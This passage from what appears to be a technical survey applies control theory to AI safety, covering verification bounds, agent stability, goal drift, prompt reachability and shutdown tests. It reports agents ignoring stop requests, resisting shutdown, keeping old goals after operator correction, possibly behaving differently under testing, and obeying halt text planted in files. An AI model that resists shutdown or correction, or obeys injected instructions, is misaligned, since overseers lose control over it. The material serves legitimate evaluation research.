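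The value-at-risk figures from the physics simulator are better read as estimates than as guarantees. With 300 runs, c is 0.16, which raises the level from 0.9 to above 1, so the formula gives no finite bound. A finite bound from this formula needs about 890 runs. A simpler bound, the highest cost observed, would need only 29 runs, the same number as for a 90% success rate in driver tests.

### Proving properties instead of sampling runs

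Sampling can miss the one starting position that leads to a crash. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry uses sampling widely because it scales, even though it cannot provide formal guarantees. The alternative is to prove that a property holds for every state in a region, which requires equations for both the network and the system it controls.

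Reachability analysis starts with a box of possible states and computes a larger set that is certain to contain every next state. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no run that starts in the box can become unsafe within those steps.

The computed sets can be much too large. Suppose the next state is x − 0.5x and x lies between −1 and 1. The true range of the next state is −0.5 to 0.5. A program that bounds the two terms separately and then adds them gets −1.5 to 1.5, so the set appears to grow when it is really shrinking. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains *alpha-beta-CROWN*, a verifier that avoids this error by keeping x as a variable and bounding each nonlinear operation between two linear functions. Where the bounds are still too loose, it splits the box and tries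 again on each part. Splitting takes much more computation as dimensions are added, because ten pieces along each axis make 100 boxes for two state variables and a million for six.

A Lyapunov function can provide a guarantee that holds for unlimited time. Researchers now often train a second neural network as this function V. A verifier then checks the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region. Researchers add any state that violates a condition to the training data, then repeat the cycle until the verifier finds no more violations.

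Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (*Hyperlyve*, 2026) made this faster by dividing the state space into regions where V is linear. They proved stability for a model of a two-joint robot arm with four state variables. Its controller has four layers of 64 neurons, or roughly 13,000 parameters. The proof took 3,194 seconds and covers joint angles up to 22.5 degrees either side of the resting position. Two rival tools reached the one-hour limit and a third returned an error. Their largest test system, an epidemic model, had ten state variables but no neural controller. They also proved that checking such functions is co-NP-complete, so the worst-case time probably grows exponentially with problem size for any method.

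The proofs can also cover a smaller share of states as the number of state variables rises. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei and Khorrami, 2026) measured how much of a box of states is taken up by a region that the system never leaves once inside. The share fell from 87% with two state variables to 30% with four, 6% with six and 0.85% with eight. Part of this drop is due to geometry, since the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions and only 1.6% in eight. Even so, the eight-variable certificate leaves more than 99% of the box uncovered.

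Verification research also covers much larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the test problems. Verifying a classifier usually means checking whether its label stays the same when one picture changes slightly, which involves a single pass through the network and no feedback. In the same competition, the problem on Lyapunov stability has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and the one on certificates for control systems has between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

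Testers can instead check a Lyapunov condition on sampled runs. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes this approach as easy to scale to any dimension, but it doesn't guarantee that the condition holds at states between the sampled ones.

### Language-model agents

Some agent tasks have a natural margin. If an agent may spend up to €1,000, the margin is the limit minus what it has spent by the end of the run, and the race-car method applies directly. However, this margin covers only spending, so an agent that spends nothing but emails the customer database to a stranger still has the full €1,000 margin. Each rule needs its own c, and for most rules nobody knows how to define one. Distance between texts is a poor substitute, because one stray space in a delete command can make it delete a different folder.

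Without a margin, a tester can score each run +1 if it fails and −1 if it doesn't. If a proportion p of runs fail, and p is at most 1 − β, the conditional value-at-risk of these scores is −1 + 2p/(1 − β). For a fixed β, this value depends only on the failure rate, so it leaves out the information from near misses.

As with driver tests, the statistical guarantees cover only conditions like those tested. The race car left those conditions when five of its 21 sensor rays went missing. An AI agent faces more varied changes, including new tools and people who try to manipulate it, and it may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

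Formal proofs are even further from applying to AI agents. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters. One benchmark consists of two image classifiers that are transformers, the basic architecture of language models. They have at most 76,000 parameters and were deliberately kept small because verification is so difficult. Some of the competition's image generators also use transformers and have at least 500,000 parameters, but they have only five inputs. Language models that run agents have billions of parameters, and there are no equations for the websites and people they deal with.

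Conditional value-at-risk can still be useful when the cost is money lost instead of a negative margin. Suppose an agent has access to an account holding €10 million and completes 50,000 independent test runs without losing anything. The worst possible cost b is the whole balance. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the average loss in the worst tenth of runs is still about €550,000, because the calculation allows for large losses too rare to have appeared in the tests. If the bank limits the account to €10,000, the bound falls to about €550. Reducing it that much through testing alone would take a million times as many runs.

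## Stability limits for an agent that changes its own controller

The race-car networks kept the same parameters throughout every run, but an AI agent can change how it makes decisions while it is working, for example by switching tools or rewriting its plan. Each change can disturb whatever the agent controls. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, calculate how quickly an agent can make such changes while stability is still guaranteed. Their theory covers agents that control physical systems, such as vehicles. For agents that mainly read and write text, researchers have instead measured how far behaviour drifts over long runs.

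### Five levels of agency

Eslami and Yu distinguish autonomy from agency. An autonomous system acts without outside help but may follow a fixed rule, as a thermostat does. A system has agency if it can change the rule while it is running. They define five levels by what the agent may change:

1. Nothing. The agent applies a fixed rule.
2. Its parameters and memory. For example, a vehicle controller might learn to brake harder when the load is heavy.
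3. Its strategy. The agent chooses among controllers or tools that its designers supplied, such as a route planner that it calls when it expects a large error.
4. Its workflow. The agent changes how its components connect, for example by inserting a module that estimates the vehicle's position before the controller acts.
5. Its goals. The agent revises what it is trying to achieve and can generate new designs for its own controller.

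Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. A language-model agent that keeps a memory file and picks its own tools is at Level 3 or above. Reasoning and tool calls take time, so a more capable agent often acts on older information.

### The minimum time between switches

Switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable alone. Each has its own Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system settles. The same physical state may have a higher value under the new controller's function, so V can jump at a switch. If switches come too often, these jumps add up to more than V falls between them.

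The calculation needs three quantities:

- g is the rate at which V falls while the agent's parameters stay fixed. After time T, V is at most e^(−gT) times its starting value.
- Lr is the cost of adaptation. Here r is the highest speed at which the parameters change, and L is how strongly such changes can push V up. Adaptation reduces the rate of decay to g − Lr.
- v is the largest factor by which V can rise at a switch, so N switches multiply it by at most v^N.

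Together, these give an upper limit on V after time T of v^N e^(−(g − Lr)T) times its starting value. If the average time between switches is τ, then N is about T/τ. The jumps raise the logarithm of V by (ln v)/τ per second, while the decay lowers it by g − Lr. The decay wins if

τ > ln(v) / (g − Lr)

An agent that learns faster has to switch less often to keep the stability guarantee. With g = 0.5 per second and v = 1.5, the minimum average time between switches is 0.81 seconds without adaptation, 1.35 seconds when Lr = 0.2, and 4.05 seconds when Lr = 0.4. At Lr = 0.5, there is no guarantee at any switching rate.

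Eslami and Yu warn that an agent may cause instability by always choosing the controller that looks best at the moment. They suggest preventing this with hysteresis, a gap between two switching thresholds. Suppose the agent switches to controller 1 when a score rises to h and to controller 2 when it falls to −h. The score must change by 2h between switches, so at a maximum rate of one unit per second, h = 0.68 ensures at least 1.36 seconds between them. A timer that blocks early switches would enforce the same minimum.

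### One margin for every kind of change

The full condition for an agent with all five levels of agency is

g > Lr + L′r′ + bd + ln(v)/τ + ln(v′)/τ′

The term L′r′ is the amount by which redesign reduces stability, where r′ is the speed at which goals and other design variables change. The largest total delay is d, and each second of delay reduces stability by b. The last two terms are the reductions from switching strategies and from changing workflows, each with its own jump and average time between changes.

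Every term on the right-hand side uses up the same margin, g. If g = 0.5, adaptation that uses 0.2 is acceptable by itself, and so is switching once per second with v = 1.5, which uses 0.41. Together they use 0.61, which exceeds g, so the guarantee no longer holds. A developer who tested the learning and the switching separately could find both acceptable and still deploy a system with no guarantee.

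The theorem behind this inequality needs a correction. It assumes that V is at least proportional to the squared size of the whole state, including the agent's parameters and goals. It also assumes that V decays towards zero while those parameters and goals stay fixed, which is possible only if they are fixed at zero. The simpler result for adaptation and switching avoids this contradiction because its V measures only the physical state. A similar change repairs the full theorem, but the repaired theorem guarantees only that the physical state and the agent's memory settle, not that the goals do.

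Eslami and Yu stress that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still be stable. They also acknowledge that bounds on quantities such as L, L′ and the harm from delay may be hard to establish for language models. To bound L, for instance, someone would have to know how much harm any update by the model could do to V. The analysis also leaves out the possibility that the agent misunderstands an instruction.

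### What the simulation tested

Eslami and Yu simulated a system with two state variables and two controllers, each stable by itself. With g = 0.609 and v = 2.2, the formula gives a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches when there is no adaptation or delay. In the text, they report an observed boundary of about 1.2 seconds, which is consistent with the formula being stricter than necessary, but in the caption to their stability map they give about 1.35 seconds. If the caption is right, the formula guaranteed stability for some switching times at which the simulated system was unstable.

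The close match may also be a coincidence. The value of g comes from the slower controller's matrix alone, but the printed equations include another term that depends on the delayed state. That term still acts at zero delay, when the delayed state is the current state. Including it reduces the decay rate of the slower controller's weakest mode from 0.61 to about 0.10 per second, and the same calculation then gives a minimum of nearly 8 seconds.

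The observed boundary rose steadily with delay, as the formula predicts. With the paper's value of b = 2.5, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the predicted minimum from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds, and 0.2 seconds raises it to 7.2 seconds. Above 0.24 seconds, the formula gives no guarantee, no matter how rarely the agent switches.

A further test combined adaptation, delay and switching in two settings:

| Quantity, per second | Stable case | Unstable case |
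|---|---|---|
| Available margin g | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | +0.217 | −4.662 |

The state settled in one case and grew without limit in the other. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remaining margin is a reliable early warning of instability. Two cases so far from the boundary are weak evidence, especially as a negative margin doesn't imply instability. The adapting parameter does not appear in the printed equation for the physical state, so adaptation, the largest deduction from the margin in the table, cannot have caused the divergence. The simulation is therefore evidence for the effects of switching and delay but does not test the effect of adaptation.

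Language models are usually too slow for a loop like this one. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using the model as a supervisor that sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability acts within milliseconds. If a call to the model fails, the previous settings stay in force. Du and Chan treat a wrong answer from the model as a disturbance of bounded size, in which case the system stays within a region whose size depends on that bound. As with Eslami and Yu's constants, someone still has to establish the bound. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

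### Measuring drift from a goal

Researchers lack usable bounds for language models, so they measure behaviour directly. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, set a goal such as maximising profit. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting carbon emissions. The drift score is how far this pressure reduced the share of the budget that the agent invested according to its original goal. If the share is 80% in a run without pressure and 60% in a run with it, the score is 0.2.

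Each test used 20 random seeds and four models from 2024. With a brief statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never invested new money in the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, agents increasingly copied that pattern. These results suggest that drift comes more from agents' tendency to continue patterns in their context than from the context's length, although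 most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and 10 seeds. It scored the current portfolio instead of cumulative investments, so an agent that corrected its mistakes could return to a drift score of zero. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift in 30 steps under pressure.

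Each model then took over for 10 steps from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted. This is closer to a test of asymptotic stability, because the agent starts away from its intended course and the test measures whether it returns. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift before, generally continued in the wrong direction. The 30-step test therefore predicted recovery poorly. The result also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after the same kind of takeover. Developers have since replaced most of these models with newer ones.

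### Whether drift levels off or grows

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a steady level instead of growing with the length of a conversation. In one task, models rewrote a passage for eight turns as three bullet points in a formal tone, while users asked for changes that conflicted with these rules. At each turn, the researchers measured drift D as the difference between the model's probabilities for the next words and those of GPT-4.1. They fitted the equation

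change in D = a + bD

A negative b (unrelated to the cost of delay above) means high drift tends to fall and low drift tends to rise. The paper interprets this as a restoring force towards −a/b, but pure noise produces the same pattern. If D is a fresh random number each turn, an unusually high value will normally be followed by a lower one, and the fitted b will be about −1. Three of the six fits gave b values between −0.96 and −1.05.

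The fitted equation is stable only if b lies between −2 and 0, because each turn multiplies the distance from the steady level by 1 + b. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the goal, b was −2.44, so each turn reverses the sign of the deviation and multiplies its size by 1.44. The fitted process is therefore unstable, but eight turns are too few to establish that the model behaves this way.

In a second task, simulated customer-service conversations, reminders reduced average divergence by a modest 6% to 12%. In the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues report that the steady level fell consistently, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

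In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed an 8-billion-parameter model's output back to it for 50 steps, starting from a single sentence about music. When the model was told to paraphrase, similarity to the original sentence settled at about 0.75, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. When it was told to summarise and then negate, similarity mostly stayed below 0.2 and the text never settled. The instruction determined whether the loop looked stable, but the experiment used only one model and one starting sentence, so the result may not generalise.

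Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, inserted text into 30-step runs of such loops, mostly using GPT-4o mini, and checked which of several clusters of similar text each run ended in. Without inserted text, 35% of paired runs ended in different clusters, which reflects ordinary variation between runs. With 400 inserted tokens, about 67% did, so the insertion added only about 32 percentage points.

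Whether a disturbance lasted depended on how much history the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, a 400-token disturbance pushed about 36% of runs out of their original cluster both immediately and at the end. When it kept the full history, the figure was about 50%, rising to between 75% and 80% with a 1,500-token disturbance. Discarding older text helped these loops recover, but it may also remove an agent's instructions.

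Lyapunov exponents measure divergence more directly, as the rate at which two almost identical runs separate. A positive exponent in a system that stays within bounds is a standard sign of chaos. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked the internal activations of models that reason step by step. It found that two nearby runs separated quickly once they chose different tokens, but it could not estimate the exponent robustly because tokens are discrete.

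*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) avoids this problem by feeding a small model continuous blends of tokens instead of single tokens. In one 2,000-step run, the most probable tokens repeated the same seven-token cycle throughout, but the exponent was 0.091 per step, so small internal differences grew by a factor of about 1.9 in each cycle. An observer who saw only the tokens would not have detected this growth.

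### Groups of agents

Engineers already measure collective stability in simpler systems. Du and Chan describe the usual approach, which represents the agents as a network and examines its Laplacian, a matrix of the connections. If each agent keeps moving its value towards its neighbours' values, disagreement shrinks towards zero at a rate set by the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue. For three agents in a line with links of strength 1, the rate is 1, and adding a link between the two end agents raises it to 3.

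This measure requires numerical states and known link strengths, whereas language-model agents exchange text. In the model Du and Chan use, a language model may also change the strength of the links while the system runs. Agreement also doesn't mean the agents are correct. If links are equally strong in both directions, the group settles on the average of its starting values, even if some of those values were badly wrong.

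Eslami and Yu note that their inequality is harder to check in a group, where one agent may control the speed of learning while another decides when to switch. No single agent can then tell whether the combined effect exceeds the margin. They suggest a shared budget or a supervisor, but leave conditions for groups to future work. Menon and colleagues' takeover experiment is a more practical starting point, because it shows drift passing from one agent to another through a shared record. A tester could extend it to a chain of agents and count the handovers before the drift score returns to zero.

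### Stable on the wrong goal

One objection to using stability as a measure of risk is that an agent can settle on the wrong goal. For example, in the system x' = −k(x − c), the state approaches c at rate k, whatever c is. If c is harmful, a higher stability score means the system approaches the harmful state faster.

Eslami and Yu's inequality likewise restricts how fast goals change but not in which direction, so an agent that shifts very slowly towards a harmful goal uses almost none of the margin. Eslami and Yu also require goals to stay within an admissible set, but someone has to define and enforce that set separately.

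Menon and colleagues tested a related case. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, after which the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal for the next 10. Three models show how the results can differ between tests:

| Model | 30 steps under pressure | Takeover from a drifted agent | Goal reversed by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Kept its goal | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |
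| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) | Kept its goal | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5.1 | Kept its goal | Returned to its goal | Adopted the new goal |

All three look equally stable in the first test. Qwen3-235B's behaviour is consistent with continuing whatever its context shows, which looks like loyalty to a goal only while the goal stays the same. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept its goal under pressure and then failed to adopt the new one. The researchers could not tell whether these models overlooked the rewritten prompt or disregarded it.

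A low drift score is a good sign only if the agent also changes course when someone with authority tells it to. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Kaplanski similarly notes that a model can be stable while repeating a false claim.

Stability also differs from safety in other ways. Tacheny's negation loop never settled, but it was following its instruction and did no harm. A system that is certain to settle may still pass through a dangerous state first. Eslami and Yu's condition limits only the average rate of switching, so it allows occasional bursts. With v = 1.5, a burst of ten switches could multiply V by up to 58 before V started to fall, and a vehicle might hit a wall in the meantime.

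To guarantee safety directly, engineers can use a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If h starts positive and its rate of change never falls below −ah, for some positive constant a, then h stays positive and the system stays safe, even if it never settles into a steady state. Du and Chan recommend passing all of a language model's outputs through safety filters, which can use barrier functions, before reaching the equipment. For a vehicle, h might be a margin like the race car's, minus the stopping distance. Most rules for language-model agents still lack such a margin.

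## Steering and stopping a language model as measures of controllability

Researchers have used two kinds of test to measure how well people can steer or stop a language model, and they call both results controllability. In one, which follows control theory, they look for the outputs that the model can be prompted to produce. In the other, which is closer to the AI standards, they check whether an agent obeys when someone tells it to stop or do something else.

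### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied Kalman's idea to text. The state is the text so far, the input is a prompt of at most k tokens placed before it, and the output is what the model writes next. The model always picks its most probable token, so a given prompt always leads to the same output. The reachable set contains every output that some permitted prompt makes the model produce. Writing the target output into the text directly does not count.

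A fully controllable model could reach every possible text from every starting text, which nobody could check. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a statistical version. They take a dataset of pairs, each with a starting text x and a target y. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if

Pr(no prompt of at most k tokens takes the model from x to y) ≤ ε

For example, if a model is 10-0.03 controllable, prompts of ten tokens or fewer can steer it to the target in at least 97% of pairs.

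The experiments used three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, with starting texts from Wikipedia and a single token as the target. For prompts of up to three tokens, the researchers used a search method of their own. For four to ten tokens they used greedy coordinate gradient, which calculates from the model's internals which token swaps look promising. Other researchers had used it to find jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. Results for Falcon-7b with up to ten tokens were:

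| Target token | Share of pairs reached | ε |
|---|---|---|
| The token that came next in the original text | 97.2% | 0.03 |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | 89.4% | 0.11 |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely | 46.4% | 0.54 |

The model and the prompt length are the same in every row, but ε varies almost twentyfold, so a value of ε cannot be interpreted without the list of targets.

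Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the tokens in the last row that the search did reach, the prompt length needed hardly depended on how likely the token was at the start. So if a model almost never produces some output in ordinary use, that is poor evidence that nobody can make it do so.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

The measured share of reachable targets is a lower bound, because a search can miss prompts that work. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁸ possible prompts of ten tokens, and a search tries only a minute fraction of them. Anyone can confirm a success by running the prompt again, so a better search can only raise the share. The measurement may therefore understate the risk from attackers, since a more skilful attacker might reach some of the 54% of targets in the last row that the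 search missed.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit from the other side, for a single self-attention layer. Self-attention is the step in a transformer where tokens exchange information. Each token's output is a weighted average of vectors, one from every token in the text. This average can be split into a part from the fixed text and a part from the k prompt tokens. To hit a target exactly, the two parts must cancel in every direction perpendicular to the target. The target is out of reach if, at any position in the fixed text,

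d > kγ, where γ = e^α σM / g

Here d is the size of the perpendicular part when the input is only the fixed text, and g is the total weight of the fixed tokens before averaging. e^α is the most weight one prompt token can get, M is the length of the longest prompt-token vector, and σ is the most the layer can stretch a vector before averaging it. If d is 6 and γ is 1.5, no prompt of three tokens or fewer can reach the target. With four tokens, the theorem no longer rules out reaching the target, but the target may still be unreachable.

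This limit is hard to use for a whole model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them. Also, α grows with the size of the vectors and appears in an exponent, so γ can quickly become too large to exclude anything. In practice, testers have only the lower bound from the search.

### Controllable sets with statistical guarantees

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from Apple, obtains guarantees by estimating what a model produces when testers draw prompts at random from a distribution they choose. The testers score each output on a bounded scale, such as formality from 0 to 1, and divide the scale into N bins.

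The first step is to fix a starting text, draw m inputs and record which bins the outputs fall into. If a bin has probability p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)^m, as in the driver tests for vehicles. To see every bin with a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, the tester needs at least N draws and

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With ten bins, p = 1% and 95% confidence, the tester needs 528 draws, or 368 with only two bins, safe and unsafe. If unsafe outputs occur once in a million draws, the tester needs about 3.7 million draws with two bins.

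The second step repeats this for many starting texts and keeps only the bins that appeared for all of them. These bins estimate the controllable set, the outputs that some input can reach from nearly every starting text. With a sample of 57, an output reachable from fewer than 90% of starting texts has less than a 0.25% chance of being kept.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for a story with a given level of formality. After each attempt, an automatic reply gave the model its score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. With no examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole formality scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target even though the feedback included the exact numbers.

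A model that ignored requests and wrote stories of random formality would still cover the whole scale, so Cheng and colleagues also measure the distance between the requested and actual formality. For Qwen3-4B with five examples, the median error was 0.09. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples was off by about 0.25, not much better than the 0.33 that random formality would give. Coverage increased steadily with model size, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Coverage may therefore fail the fourth test for a risk metric, because it partly repeats what a capability benchmark measures.

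Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the estimated set is unreachable with high confidence. Their theorem supports only the weaker claim that the target's probability is below p for the chosen inputs. They acknowledge that the guarantees don't carry over to another input distribution. This matters for security because a prompt that an attacker has optimised token by token has almost no chance of appearing in a sample of ordinary requests. Their method describes what ordinary users can get from a model, whereas the search by Bhargava and colleagues comes closer to showing what an attacker can get.

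### ControlBench

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define controllability as the second kind of property, obedience to authority. A controllable system lets explicit signals interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and remains useful when there are no such signals. They set five requirements:

- Authority: higher-priority signals override the agent's task.
- Interruptibility: a stop takes effect in time and also blocks other routes to the same end.
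- Runtime enforceability: controls bind the system during use, beyond whatever training has encouraged.
- Persistence: a control stays in force over many steps and cannot be forgotten or bypassed.
- Auditability: logs let people inspect what the controls did.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, ControlBench, has 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories of harmful activity, such as tampering with trusted software or gathering information about internal systems. Each task is designed to combine an objective, a restriction or stop condition, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging failure. They tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 and OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, in three settings: one with no added safeguards; "SafeSkills", which added safety instructions from a public library; and "AutoSkills", which selected instructions automatically and wrote new ones after bad sessions.

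| Failure rate | No safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tasks | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Internal reconnaissance | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Establishing lasting access | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The overall improvement of four or five percentage points is only about two standard errors if the runs are independent. The agent without safeguards also had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the other two had 600 seconds and five retries. The shorter time limit may account for some of the improvement, because it leaves less time to do harm.

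A larger problem is that the failure rate of 0.63 is better evidence that the agent often fails to refuse harmful work than that it fails to stop when told. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each session by whether the agent had done something substantially harmful. The published examples are harmful requests disguised as a series of innocent-looking steps. One asks the agent to collect a company's secret keys so that it can redact them in a guide. None contains a stop signal. Li and colleagues say that the clearest failures involve controls that must persist, including stop signals, but they give no separate rate for those cases. ControlBench also does not measure how quickly an agent stops or how useful it remains when nobody intervenes, although its definition includes both.

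### How often agents stop when told

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, directly test whether an agent stops when asked. They cut off a recording of an agent at work at a random point, insert a request to stop and observe how the agent responds. The request takes one of six forms, including a plain "Stop now", an emergency halt from a human overseer and a warning that the token budget is nearly used up. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse or first ask a controller to check whether the request carries the operator's digital signature. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

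Seven models went through 63,000 such tests, which used recordings from three sources. Non-compliance averaged 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks. On SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents, it averaged 1.4%.

The rates behind these averages varied widely with the benchmark, the request and the stage of the task. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-chat, its failure rate was 6.1% overall but 18.2% for the plain request to stop. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% early in the recordings to 6.1% near the end, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% to 2.9%. A tester who used only one request at one point in one kind of task could therefore report almost any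 of these figures.

Agents may also behave better if they detect that they are being tested. Biyani and colleagues used two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. With the stop request included, the estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests were rated about as likely to be evaluations as real use was. The models under test may detect different cues from the two models that made these estimates.

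Older models stopped far less reliably in a smaller study. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt signal after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They never mentioned the signal when it appeared in a command's output, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same setup.

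Munirathinam also had the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its commands, end the run whenever the halt signal appeared. This worked in all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the models had to stop themselves. Because the harness did the stopping, the 120 successes measure the controllability of the whole system, not how readily the models stop on their own.

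Two studies of redirection also find weaknesses. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six models with users who added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models from five families while they were reasoning, either with a time limit or with new information. Models that did well without interruptions did not necessarily do well with them, and the study concludes that interruptibility is a distinct capability. This is some evidence that redirection tests provide information that tests of general capability do not.

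### Whether unclear instructions explain the failures

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, built a test in which a shutdown would prevent an agent from finishing its task, and some models resisted the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in this test and concluded that the model was mistakenly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt explicitly gave priority to complying with shutdown, the resistance disappeared.

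This is good evidence against the idea that Gemini 2.5 Pro had survival as a goal in itself. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is harmless. Critics say the original instructions were already fairly clear. They also point out that stopping an agent prevents it from achieving whatever goal it has, so any goal can give it a reason to resist. In this test the goal came from the prompt, and a better prompt could correct it. If training had given the agent a different goal, a clearer prompt might not help. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the agent's context.

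Their results suggest that doubt about who sent a request explains much of the non-compliance but not all of it. Before adding the signature check, they ran the same requests as plain text, without naming a trusted operator or giving the agent a way to verify the sender. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.5% in this version to 11.7% in the later one for Qwen, and from 29.1% to 3.9% for Kimi K3. The later version named a trusted operator, let the agent check the signature and reminded it of that option in each request, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

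Some agents still failed to comply after the controller had confirmed the signature. These cases made up 61% of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench, or between about 0.2% and 0.9% of all requests. Biyani and colleagues used another model to classify the reasons that agents gave. Agents put the task first in 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the source of the recordings. On Terminal-Bench, they called the request suspicious in 39%. On SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing in 18.5% of cases, which looks more like confusion about the interface than resistance. An agent's stated reason may differ from what caused its behaviour.

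If an operator can't stop an agent, the damage is the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting how often this will happen. If wording has a large effect, the non-compliance rate measured with one wording is a poor guide to the rate with another. In the Terminal-Bench runs without a signature check, non-compliance was 31.1% for the token-budget warning and 3.1% for the overseer's emergency halt.

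### Whose control

A model can be more controllable in one of the two senses and less controllable in the other. Suppose that short prompts can drive a model to any output from any starting text, so that ε is zero and the model is perfectly controllable by the first definition. The operator can always find a prompt that makes it stop, but an attacker can just as easily find one that makes it delete the backups. An attacker couldn't steer a model that ignored all input, but the operator couldn't stop it either.

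Control engineers avoid this problem by giving the operator and the outside world separate inputs:

x' = Ax + Bu + Ew

Here u is the operator's input and w is the disturbance. The matrices B and E determine how u and w affect the system, so it can be fully controllable through u while w barely affects it. An agent reads its operator's instructions and a stranger's web page in the same context, which is closer to the case B = E. A single controllability score can't measure how well a developer has separated the operator's influence from the web page's.

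Biyani and colleagues measured both sides. As well as sending genuine requests, they planted the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. Agents should ignore such text, so here stopping is the failure. Each model met 32 planted requests, with no signature check available. The table gives the percentage of failures on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
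|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 81 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 47 |
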